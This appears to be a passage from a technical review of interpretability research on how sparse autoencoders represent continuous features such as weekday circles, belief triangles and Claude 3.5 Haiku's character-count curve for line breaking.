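PCA on the decoder directions of GPT-2's weekday latents also gives the right order, but much less clearly. Decoder directions leave out how the latents combine. Many of these latents fire on several days with different strengths, and that firing pattern carries information about the order.

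Suppose a dictionary has seven weekday latents with perpendicular directions, so the directions alone show no order. Suppose also that for each day, that day's latent fires with strength 1 and the latents for the days before and after fire with strength 0.5. The reconstructions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.67 for neighbouring days, 0.17 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. If all days were equally common, the first two principal components of the reconstructions would hold 81% of the variance and show the days in order around a ring.

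This means the SAE's firing might create the circle. But Mistral's own activations on weekday prompts also formed a circle when the team projected them onto the plane from the cluster, and that projection doesn't depend on which latents fire. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also reports that projecting activations onto the space spanned by a group's decoder directions recovers continuous shapes more faithfully than partial reconstructions do.

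### Does the model use the circle?

A model could contain a circle without using it, so the team tested whether it was used with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The prompts covered every combination of the seven days with one to seven steps, and of the twelve months with one to twelve steps.

| Model | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
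| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the calendar circles but does calendar arithmetic no better than chance. This fits the finding by Karkada and colleagues that word co-occurrence alone can produce such circles.

In Llama and Mistral, the team changed the internal representation of the day and measured the effect on the answer. They took the activation at the day's token, reduced it to its top five principal components across the prompts, and fitted a linear map from these to a circle, with day k at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). To replace Monday with Thursday, they set the circle coordinates to Thursday's and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle to compute its answer, the answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

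In early layers, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a Thursday prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token. Changing the circle also usually worked better than replacing all five components, but the comparison is uneven because the five-component replacement left the rest of the activation alone. Traces of Monday could remain there, while the circle intervention averaged them away.

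Another weakness is that the fitted map uses the correct order of the days. Seven equidistant points span only six dimensions, so a linear map from five of those dimensions could put them roughly on a circle in any order. An intervention on such a circle might still work, because it would pick out the right day. Fitting the map to the days in a scrambled order would be a useful control.

The plane from the SAE cluster is better evidence, because the clustering and PCA used no information about the order of the days. The team measured success by subtracting the new answer's logit, the model's score for that token, from the old answer's and averaging the results. A negative average means that the model now scores the new answer higher. In layer 8 of Mistral, a circle fitted to that layer gave −2.58, or typical odds of about 13 to 1 for the new answer, and the SAE plane gave −2.01, or about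 7 to 1. The SAE plane transferred better to other layers. When the team used both layer-8 circles in layer 6, the SAE version gave −2.32, while the fitted one gave 0.03, which means that the two answers scored about the same on average.

The team then moved the activation to points across the plane, including some where no day normally lies. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

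These experiments show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they find the answer by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a different method in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from such a prompt into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The circle was present at the token for the starting month. At the last token, it appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, but the model had already combined the two numbers by layer 18.

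### Seven points or a continuous ring

In the original plots, the days sit in seven clumps with nothing between them. Engels and colleagues looked for intermediate values using phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, the early phrase moved towards Sunday and the late one towards Tuesday, which they took as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

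Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found a small shift of the same kind in Llama 3.1 8B. Stating a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as much. They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by at most about a minute. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early phrases, changed it by one to two hours.

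Prompts that were ambiguous between two days didn't fill the gaps either. As a prompt became less definite about the day, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it. The evidence therefore favours seven separate states arranged in a circle, at least in this model. In Mistral, "weekend" does sit between two days, but one extra point isn't enough to show that the ring is continuous.

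This also affects the claim that the weekday feature is irreducible. Under the strict definition, seven exact points in a plane are a mixture, because any two of them lie on a line, which is lower-dimensional and excludes the other five. They look irreducible only on the softened score, where the best band contains a modest share of the points. The definition fits a continuous circle much better.

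### How much the search found

Most clusters had no obvious shape.

| Model | Clusters | Inspected by eye | Clearest finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,000 | about 500 | Days, months, years |
| Mistral 7B | about 2,700 | about 2,000 | Days, months |

The team also grouped latents by how often they fire together, using Jaccard similarity, but found no comparably interesting clusters. One likely reason is that latents for different days seldom fire strongly on the same token, so the similarity of their directions links them better than co-occurrence does. Clarke and colleagues later found a weekday group from co-occurrence, but it depended on a latent that fired alongside the others.

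The days and months are in calendar order around their circles, which is hard to explain by the objection in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that researchers notice the shapes they expect. Seven points placed at random around a ring would be in calendar order, in one direction or the other, once in 360 tries, and twelve points once in about 20 million. The team that found the circles looked at only a few planes per cluster, so luck could conceivably explain one weekday circle but not the months.

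The objection is stronger as an explanation of the low yield. The researchers looked at flat slices of at most five dimensions, usually with each point coloured by its token. A shape that needed three dimensions, or that depended more on context than on the current word, could easily have looked like a blob.

The two scores aren't specific to circles, and other GPT-2 clusters ranked above the ones the team had picked out. When Engels and colleagues ordered all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the scores another way moved the months down to 105th. The researchers don't know whether the other high-scoring clusters contain shapes they failed to recognise, or whether better clustering would find more such features or models have few of them.

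### A search for triangles in Gemma 2 9B

One way around this is to choose a different shape in advance and search for it with controls. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson looked for simplexes, a family of shapes that includes triangles and tetrahedra. A model might use one to represent uncertainty. If a passage could be in the first, second or third person, the model's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. Each belief is a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners and the most uncertainty at the centre. Small transformers develop shapes like this when trained on artificial sequences generated by a process with hidden states.

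Levinson used an SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and grouped latents whose decoder directions lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. For each group, Levinson then used a small neural network to try to describe the reconstructed activations as mixtures of a few corner points, and kept the groups that needed at least three corners before adding more stopped improving the fit much. This left 13 priority clusters of 4 to 26 latents, 11 with three corners and two with four. As a control, Levinson divided the same latents into random groups with the same distribution of sizes, and three passed the same screening.

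A group can pass without encoding a mixture, because several latents could each cover one region of the triangle. The best single latent might then predict the model's behaviour as well as the position in the triangle does. Levinson therefore tested which of the two better predicted the probabilities of 50 possible next tokens.

| Test | Priority clusters that passed (of 13) | Random groups that passed (of 3) |
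|---|---|---|
| Points near the corners | 3 | 0 |
| Points in the interior | 4 | 0 |
| At least one of these | 5 | 0 |

Levinson treats the contrast between five and zero as the central result, but three controls are too few to support it. If we shuffled the labels "priority" and "random" among the 16 groups, all three controls would land among the 11 failures about 29% of the time. Two of the controls are also far larger than any priority cluster, with 47 and 51 latents.

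The test also gives the triangle an advantage. A position in the triangle takes two numbers and can depend on every latent in the group, but it is compared with a single latent. Two unrelated latents could together outperform either one alone without encoding a belief. A regression on two or three latents from the group would be a fairer comparison.

Levinson also pushed activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the text changed to match that corner's description. The eight priority clusters with clear enough descriptions for this test scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and the random control groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36. Only one priority cluster scored higher than every control, and it was also the only one to pass both this test and a prediction test.

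That cluster has six latents, and its corners seem to correspond to third-, first- and second-person text. The second-person corner is doubtful because the judging model could rarely recognise its text even without intervention. The cluster also passed the prediction test only near the corners. In the interior, where a mixture should matter most, position in the triangle explained none of the variation in next-token probabilities, while the best single latent explained about 9%.

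## Why an SAE spreads many latents over one continuous quantity

The values of a continuous quantity can lie on a smooth curve or surface in activation space, called a manifold. The simplest example is a circle, which fits in a plane, so latents along two axes are enough to represent it. Yet Engels and colleagues had to combine clusters of latents to see the circles they found. SAE training can reward tiling, in which many latents each cover a small part of the manifold.

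### Covering a circle

Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Latent activations can't be negative, so the SAE needs four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, to cover both axes. A point at angle θ activates two of them, with strengths |cos θ| and |sin θ|. The reconstruction is exact, and the L1 penalty ranges from 1 on an axis to 1.41 halfway between two axes.

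Now suppose that m latents point in evenly spaced directions and only the nearest one fires. If that latent is at an angle φ from the point, the activation that minimises the squared error is cos φ, which leaves an error of sin²φ. The L1 penalty is therefore at most 1, and because φ is never more than π/m, the squared error is at most sin²(π/m). The cosine between neighbouring latents is cos(2π/m), which approaches 1 as m grows.

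The two nearest latents can also fire together and reconstruct the point exactly, with activations whose L1 norm is at most 1/cos(π/m). The table compares these options, using a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.1 for the average loss.

| Latents | Active at once | Highest L1 | Worst squared error | Average loss | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.127 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.147 | 0.71 |
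| 8 | 2 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.105 | 0.97 |
| 24 | 2 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.97 |

More latents therefore allow a sparser code. Eight latents do better than the four on the axes if they overlap, but if they fire one at a time, they are too coarse. The gains soon run out, because the strengths in an exact reconstruction of a vector of length 1 cannot add up to less than 1.

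These are best-case figures. In a ReLU SAE, which has the simple encoder described earlier, a latent's strength rises gradually from zero at the edge of its region. Neighbouring latents therefore have to overlap, and their strengths only approximate the ideal ones.

### Common manifolds against rare features

A latent that refines a circle could have represented something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled this choice by adapting a theory of how neural networks divide their capacity. They assumed that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then a sum over features:

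loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents devoted to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on it with that many latents. The nᵢ add up to the dictionary width N. The team acknowledges that absorption breaks these assumptions.

If every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each. The best dictionary of N latents then covers the N most common features, and widening it always adds new features.

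A manifold can keep absorbing latents. Suppose the loss on each feature falls as n^(−β), and the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). At the optimum, one more latent must reduce the total loss equally wherever it goes, which gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is greater than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of the dictionary used for new features shrinks towards zero. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide covers only about five times as many features. With the same values, the most common feature takes up about a third of the latents in a very wide dictionary.

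A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where only the most common feature was a manifold, with α = 0.5 and β much smaller. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents represented the manifold. We can reproduce this figure with β = 0.05 by finding the point where adding a latent for the manifold helps as much as adding one for the next undiscovered feature.

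### Does this happen in practice?

The answer depends on α and β, and nobody knows either for a real language model. To see what β might be, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. ReLU SAEs tiled a circle with 4, 8 and 24 latents, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. On higher-dimensional spheres, the loss could keep falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, β was only about 0.05.

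However, all the points on these manifolds were the same distance from the origin. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about 2d latents, where d is the dimension of the space containing the feature. That is one latent for each of the two directions along each axis, or four for a circle. Both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs behaved this way. The team considers varying distances more realistic, since a feature's intensity can vary, and calls this probably the strongest argument against the harmful case. The distance also varied in GPT-2's weekday circle, which made it look more like a cone.

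The encoder probably explains this. Suppose a latent's threshold makes it fire within 45° of its direction when the activation has length 1. At length 0.5 it never fires, and at length 2 it fires within 69°. A narrow tile therefore works properly only near one length. The four latents on the axes need no threshold, so they work at every length.

The evidence about α is harder to interpret. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in some Gemma SAEs by how often they fire and found that the frequencies fell with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74. They inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, assuming one latent per feature. But in their model the slope is −(1 + α), so α would be between −0.43 and −0.26. They assumed a positive α in the derivation, but a value below β would point towards the harmless case. Tiling could have flattened the slope by replacing a few common latents with many rarer ones.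 They also used the scaling laws of language models to make what they call a highly speculative guess that α is between 0.07 and 0.34. Any value in that range would be harmful if β is 0.05.

Dense tiling should give many latents a near-copy as their nearest neighbour. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest-neighbour cosines were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a nearest-neighbour cosine above 0.97. In a dictionary with 262,000 latents, the researchers found that one latent in each of these pairs was dead, and many of the live ones fired on single digits or letters. They wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold there before training killed one latent in each pair.

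A dictionary for the image classifier Inception-v1 had many more close pairs. These could just be duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to prevent because two identical latents can split one latent's activation between them without increasing the penalty.

The lack of near-copies in Gemma rules out only very fine tiling. On a circle, neighbouring latents have a cosine above 0.97 only if there are at least 26 of them. On a sphere in eight dimensions, even 10,000 evenly spread latents would have nearest-neighbour cosines of only about 0.8. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that groups of latents do tile manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B.

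The geometry of a layer also seems to affect how much a wider dictionary helps. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) analysed 844 public SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it estimated how fast reconstruction error falls as the dictionary widens, along with the dimension and curvature of the manifold the activations lie on. Dimension and curvature predicted the rate for layers left out of the fit, which a layer's depth alone could not do reliably.

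Most layers had SAEs of only two shared widths, so Zaher and colleagues could not tell whether the error was falling slowly or included a part that extra width cannot remove. They therefore trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds whose dimension and curvature varied independently. Dimension controlled how quickly the error fell as width increased, and curvature controlled how much remained at the largest width. This supports the idea that how much extra latents help depends on the manifold's shape, but it doesn't show how many of Gemma's latents are tiles.

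### How many directions a feature needs

The number of latents needed to tile a feature rises steeply with its dimension. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a lower bound for a feature of strength t that can point in any direction within a d-dimensional subspace, or at least within a patch of it. If at most k latents may fire for the feature at once, with k less than d, then reconstructing every point to within a distance ε takes at least

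N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

latents, where C doesn't depend on ε. Once k reaches d, d directions reconstruct everything exactly, if strengths can be negative. The table shows how many times larger the minimum becomes when ε is divided by ten.

| Dimension of the feature | 1 active | 2 active | 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | no tiling needed | no tiling needed |
| 3 | 100 | 3.2 | no tiling needed |
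| 6 | 100,000 | 100 | 10 |

Allowing even one more latent to fire can therefore greatly reduce the number of latents needed. The bound doesn't apply to a thin curve that winds through six dimensions, because the tiles need to cover only the curve. A number of latents proportional to 1/ε could cover it while firing one at a time.

The bound describes an SAE in which few latents can fire, but it doesn't show whether training would lead to so few firing. The paper's second result concerns the L1 penalty, which makes the best strengths slightly too low. If there is one latent on each of d axes, and a point isn't too close to zero on any of them, every strength falls short by the same amount δ. Together, the shortfalls form a vector of length δ√d along a diagonal. A new latent on that diagonal can make up part of the shortfall on every axis while adding only one strength to the penalty. The paper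 proves that adding this latent lowers the average loss, even though the original latents could already reach every point.

The same happens in a dictionary of fixed size if it has spare latents. Suppose it contains the correct axes plus duplicates of some of them. Turning one duplicate gradually towards the diagonal fragments the dictionary further, and the loss falls from the start and throughout the turn. The correct axes with duplicates are therefore not a local minimum.

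This proof shows where the path starts, but not that training ends with one latent firing at a time. It also considers only one feature, so the duplicate has no other feature to represent. In a real dictionary, the duplicate might reduce the loss more by representing a rare feature, the trade-off that Michaud and colleagues modelled. Finally, the proof assumes ideal strengths for every input. A trained encoder may not be able to produce them, which could explain why SAEs with the same kind of penalty stopped at 2d latents when the distance from the origin varied.

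TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, and the paper says its analysis does not establish that they must fragment features. It tested them on artificial activations, each the sum of four features with 1 to 16 dimensions. The table gives the average number of latents that accounted for 90% of the SAE's contribution to a feature.

| Latents active per input | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
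|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

With 64 active latents, the counts are close to 2d, which again suggests a pair of latents for each axis. If the features' dimensions are spread evenly, four features need about 34 active latents on average, so a limit of 32 is slightly too low. Only the largest features fragmented, and the SAE then explained 47% of the variation within their subspaces, down from 93%. For TopK SAEs, the limit on active latents may therefore matter more than the width.

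However, a high limit on active latents doesn't always prevent tiling. When a circle was the only feature to learn, a TopK SAE with 256 latents, four active at a time, still gave its latents narrow regions of the circle. Two active latents would have been enough, but the SAE had no other features to represent with the other two.

### Groups of directions

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes SASA, a design whose basic unit is a group of decoder directions. The encoder computes a strength for every direction, and the groups with the largest overall strength fire. Sparsity is counted by group, so using every direction in an active group is no less sparse than using one, which removes the reason to tile. A penalty encourages each group to use no more dimensions than it needs. For a single feature, the paper proves that if the groups are large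 enough and this penalty is small enough, the best solution puts the whole feature in one group. The proof doesn't cover several features at once.

The main test used layer 7 of GPT-2 small. SASA had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active on each token. The comparison SAEs were a TopK, a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE, each with the same total of 24,576 directions, of which 120 were active. The table gives the best of their three scores on each measure.

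| Measure | Best of the three SAEs | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption, first letters of words | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Absorption, ten families such as weekdays | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the family member, such as Monday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Predicting firing from a written label | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The lost performance in the first row roughly quadruples, from 0.3% to 1.3%, so the change is larger than it looks. SASA's advantage on first letters depends on the settings. With 60 active directions, the BatchTopK SAE had slightly less absorption (9.1%) than SASA (10.7%).

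The test of family members is biased towards groups. It compared one group with up to six latents, but a latent qualified only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples. That would usually exclude a latent that fires only on Monday, even though such latents identify the day. Allowing 24 directions instead of six narrowed the gap from 17 percentage points to 8. A fairer comparison would choose latents by how well they distinguish the members.

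Editing activations gives better evidence that a group can capture something the model uses. The researchers gave Mistral 7B prompts that repeat a sentence containing a month, with the second copy cut off just before the month. They then removed one group's subspace from the activation where the month first appears. The probability of a month name coming next fell from 86% to 41%, while removing other groups or random subspaces left it at 85% or more. A similar edit for weekdays lowered the probability of a weekday name from 90% to 45%. These probabilities cover any month or weekday name, so the edits don't test whether the model uses a position within the group to choose a particular one.

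A group of latents may represent more than one feature. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional space. So although counting latents can overestimate the number of features, counting groups instead could underestimate it.

### Reading a crowded neighbourhood

A dense cluster of latents may tile one continuous quantity, with each latent covering part of its range. It may also be a set of distinct features with similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, or a set of composed latents that share parts. High cosine similarity between latents that rarely fire together is consistent with all three. To check for tiling, researchers can vary the suspected quantity and see whether neighbouring latents fire in turn. They can also reconstruct activations from all the latents in the cluster, as Engels and colleagues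 did, and look for a continuous shape.

If the latents tile a continuous quantity, the boundaries between them may be arbitrary. On an evenly filled circle, rotating all 24 latents by 5° leaves the loss unchanged, so the data don't determine where one latent's region ends and the next begins. Giving each latent its own label would suggest categories that the model doesn't have. This matters less for the days of the week, because the activations form seven clumps, and latents centred on those clumps would reflect real divisions.

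Tiling can also make a common quantity look like many rare features. If 24 latents divide a circle equally, each fires on only a twenty-fourth of the quantity's occurrences. These latents may be among the rare ones that Li and colleagues found leaning towards the axes along which activations vary most.

A latent from a wider SAE can improve a narrower one without representing a new feature. Suppose the narrower SAE covers a circle with three latents, 120° apart, that fire one at a time. For a point halfway between two of them, the active latent fires with strength 0.5 and leaves a squared error of 0.75. A latent from the wider SAE that points straight at this point has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest neighbours, and would reconstruct the point exactly on its own. In the stitching test by Bussmann and Leask, the old latent keeps firing alongside it, and its unneeded contribution of length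 0.5 leaves a squared error of 0.25. This is still lower than 0.75, so the new latent would count as novel and helpful, although it only divides the same circle more finely.

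## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

Tiling is easier to interpret when researchers know which quantity the latents divide up and can follow how the model uses it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They found latents that tile a curve and attention heads that compute with the same curve.

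### The task

Many emails, court rulings and code files have line breaks at a fixed width. To predict a break, a model has to determine whether the next word fits on the line. Its only input is a list of token numbers, which doesn't include each token's length in characters.

In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line is 42 characters long and ends with "atomic number 13, also called". Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, so the model predicts it. In ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

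### Ten latents and one curve

The researchers began with a 10-million-latent crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents can contribute to several layers at once. Two latents were active on "called", one that fires about 35 to 55 characters into a line and another that fires at about 45 to 65. To find others, the researchers averaged each latent's activation at every character count and looked for latents whose average activation varied smoothly and strongly with the count.

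Ten latents in the early layers fitted this description. Their ranges overlap, so for most character counts, two are active. The ranges get wider further along the line.

The team then examined the activations without the dictionary, averaging the layer-2 activations at each count from 1 to 150 and running PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and within them the averages formed a single winding curve, much like a helix. A linear readout still explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, because it needs only one direction along which the curve rises steadily.

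To connect the two descriptions, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone. The averaged reconstructions followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. As the count rises, one latent weakens while the next strengthens, which moves the reconstruction from the first latent's decoder direction towards the second's. The ten strengths therefore specify a point on the curve and can be roughly recovered from that point.

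The model's count is imprecise. Classifiers trained to read it from the activations had a typical error of five characters, so the latents' broad ranges may partly reflect this imprecision.

### Why distant counts can have similar directions

Ten decoder directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another in six dimensions. The cosines between decoder directions are positive for latents with neighbouring ranges, then become negative and then positive again as the ranges get further apart. The team calls this pattern ringing. It also appears in the averaged activations, so the dictionary did not create it.

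A circle shows where ringing comes from. Suppose we want each point to have a direction similar to those of its immediate neighbours and perpendicular to all the rest. This is possible with one dimension per point. With only five dimensions, the best approximation keeps a constant and the two slowest waves around the circle. If the neighbourhoods are very narrow, the cosine between two points separated by an angle θ is then about

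(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

| Angle between points | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

Points on opposite sides of the circle have more similar directions than points 108° apart, even though the values they represent are no more alike. A modest positive cosine similarity between two latents can therefore be a side effect of fitting a curve into few dimensions.

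The curve is a compromise between giving each count its own perpendicular direction and putting all the counts on one straight line. Separate directions for 150 counts would use up a lot of dimensions. A straight line would require either very long activations or very small gaps between counts. It would also make two counts harder to compare, because a linear map can stretch or flip a line through the origin but cannot rotate one part of it onto another.

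### Comparing the count with the line width

Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting. A typical head in the first layer attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. While one such head attends to the break, it pushes the activation towards the directions for 5 to 20 characters and away from those for 30 to 80. After about eight tokens, it no longer attends to the break and its default estimate is 40 characters, which it adjusts if the recent tokens are unusually short or long.

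The output of each of these heads lies almost on a straight line, but the heads switch at different distances from the line break, and their outputs add up to a curve. Estimates from five heads in the first layer had an R² of 0.93 with the true count, where 1 is a perfect fit. Using eleven heads from the first two layers raised this to 0.97.

The model also needs the line width, so at each line break it stores the length of the finished line on a second curve with its own latents. Attention heads called boundary heads compare the two curves, using a query from the current token that carries the count so far and a key from an earlier line break that carries the width.

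Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely the directions for character counts align with those for line widths. In the residual stream, each count's direction is closest to that of the equal width, but their cosine is only about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices transform the directions, the cosine reaches nearly 1, and the closest match is a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is nearly full. For example, a head with an offset of five characters would respond most at 45 characters in 50-character text and at 95 in 100-character text. A random head in the same layer showed almost no alignment. The exact cosine depends on the choice of coordinates, as Yao and colleagues' argument about keys implies, but the head's dot product does not.

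The model combines several boundary heads with different offsets, because one head is not enough to distinguish every distance. The first head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Each head's output lies nearly on a straight line, but their sum follows a curve in two dimensions, where every distance has its own position.

### Checking whether the next word fits

By about 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. If both quantities added to the same direction, having 8 characters left and a 4-character word would look the same as having 4 characters left and an 8-character word.

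The team fitted such a boundary to average activations in three dimensions and tested it on real text. A randomly chosen line break scored higher than a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time. This leaves some of the decision unexplained, including how the model handles words made of several tokens. The team also didn't work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

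### Changing the count and misleading it

The researchers tested whether the model uses these curves by changing them. Removing the main components of the count made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. At the last two tokens of the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Making this swap in only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar swap in the two dimensions for characters remaining also controlled whether the line broke.

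These swaps moved the activation from one point on the curve to another. They show that position on the curve matters, but not how the model would treat points off the curve. Engels and colleagues did test off-curve points for weekdays.

The team also used the mechanism to build inputs that disrupt the count. In code diffs, the string "@@" can mark where to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to it there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line length, those heads attended to it as well as to the preceding line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line break.

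Most of the 180 two-character strings tested in the same positions lowered the probability of a line break only moderately. The few with large effects mostly came from code, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. This supports the mechanism well because the researchers chose "@@" based on what the heads do in other contexts. But strings from code could also change the model's prediction of the document type, and a correlation with attention doesn't fully separate the two effects.

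### The curve and the boundaries between latents

The curve is part of the model's representation rather than a product of the dictionary, since it appears in averages computed without the dictionary, later heads compute with it, and moving along it changes the output. The model has to calculate the character count because it depends on everything since the last line break, whereas word co-occurrence alone can put the months on a circle.

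The case for the boundaries between latents is weaker. A boundary head rotates the whole curve at once, and its comparison doesn't depend on where one latent gives way to the next, so a dictionary with differently placed latents could describe the same computation.

However, the boundaries are not arbitrary in the way they would be on an evenly filled circle. Three dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, which Gurnee and colleagues call "in some sense *canonical*". They suggest that the start of the line anchors the first latent and so helps fix the rest. They conclude that the runaway tiling Michaud and colleagues warned about does not happen here. But all three dictionaries were crosscoders, and the same training pressures could divide the curve the same way each time. Their agreement therefore shows that the division is repeatable, but doesn't establish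 that the model has ten categories of line position.

The dictionaries did split the count by line width and by how full the line is. Three latents fire over the same range of roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one fires at any line width, one prefers wide lines and one prefers nearly full lines. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reserves the term "capture" for groups with no more latents than the space has dimensions, and reports that trained SAEs rarely achieve it. Ten latents in six dimensions narrowly miss that standard.

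Describing a boundary head with latents takes a table of how strongly each count latent interacts with each width latent, while the geometric description needs only two curves and an offset. The team calls the extra detail a "complexity tax". But the latents led the team to the curves. An earlier attempt without the dictionary made little progress because the team had trained classifiers for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of position and line width. The team also had to test the latents on text wrapped at known widths, because dozens of them seemed vaguely related to line breaks in the examples where they fire.

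### Tests in other models

The original study covers one model and one narrow task, and outsiders cannot inspect Haiku's activations. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same structure in open models, using standard SAEs for three of them. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, it found latents that each fire most strongly at a particular distance into the line. Three components accounted for 97% of the variance between counts in Llama and 94% in Gemma, while six accounted for 95% in Haiku.

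Projecting the activations onto the directions of the selected latents preserved the curve well in both models. This is weaker evidence of tiling than rebuilding the curve from the latents' activation strengths, because a large enough set of directions can span three dimensions even if the latents don't tile the curve.

All the lines in this test were about 150 characters wide, so the count and the number of characters remaining always added up to about 150, and the curve could represent either one. In three of the models, the curve also completed a turn in about 155 characters, which may reflect the width of the test text more than anything built into the models.

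GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20% of line breaks, and T-Tech found a much less orderly curve in the activations of the one it examined. Pythia-410m predicted 64%, even though it is smaller than the largest GPT-2. T-Tech suspects that differences in training data matter more than size.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on the curve in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing its three components greatly increased errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained a small add-on to the early layers to bring the curve closer to an ideal helix, without training on the model's predictions. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

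But copying just the cleaner helix into the original model only reduced the error to 12.9, so most of the improvement came from changes outside the helix. An orderly curve can be useful in a model's computation and still be only part of what later layers use.

The same mechanism also seems to serve other tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), two of whom worked on the Haiku study, asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a set number of words. Three attention heads in one layer responded at different distances from the end of the sentence. When the prompt instead contained random strings of equal length, the heads' queries and keys lay on matching curves with the same ringing. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of earlier strings with activations from shorter strings, the model ended the next string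 sooner. The heads' output also signalled approaching ends in tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, though the researchers picked these examples by hand.

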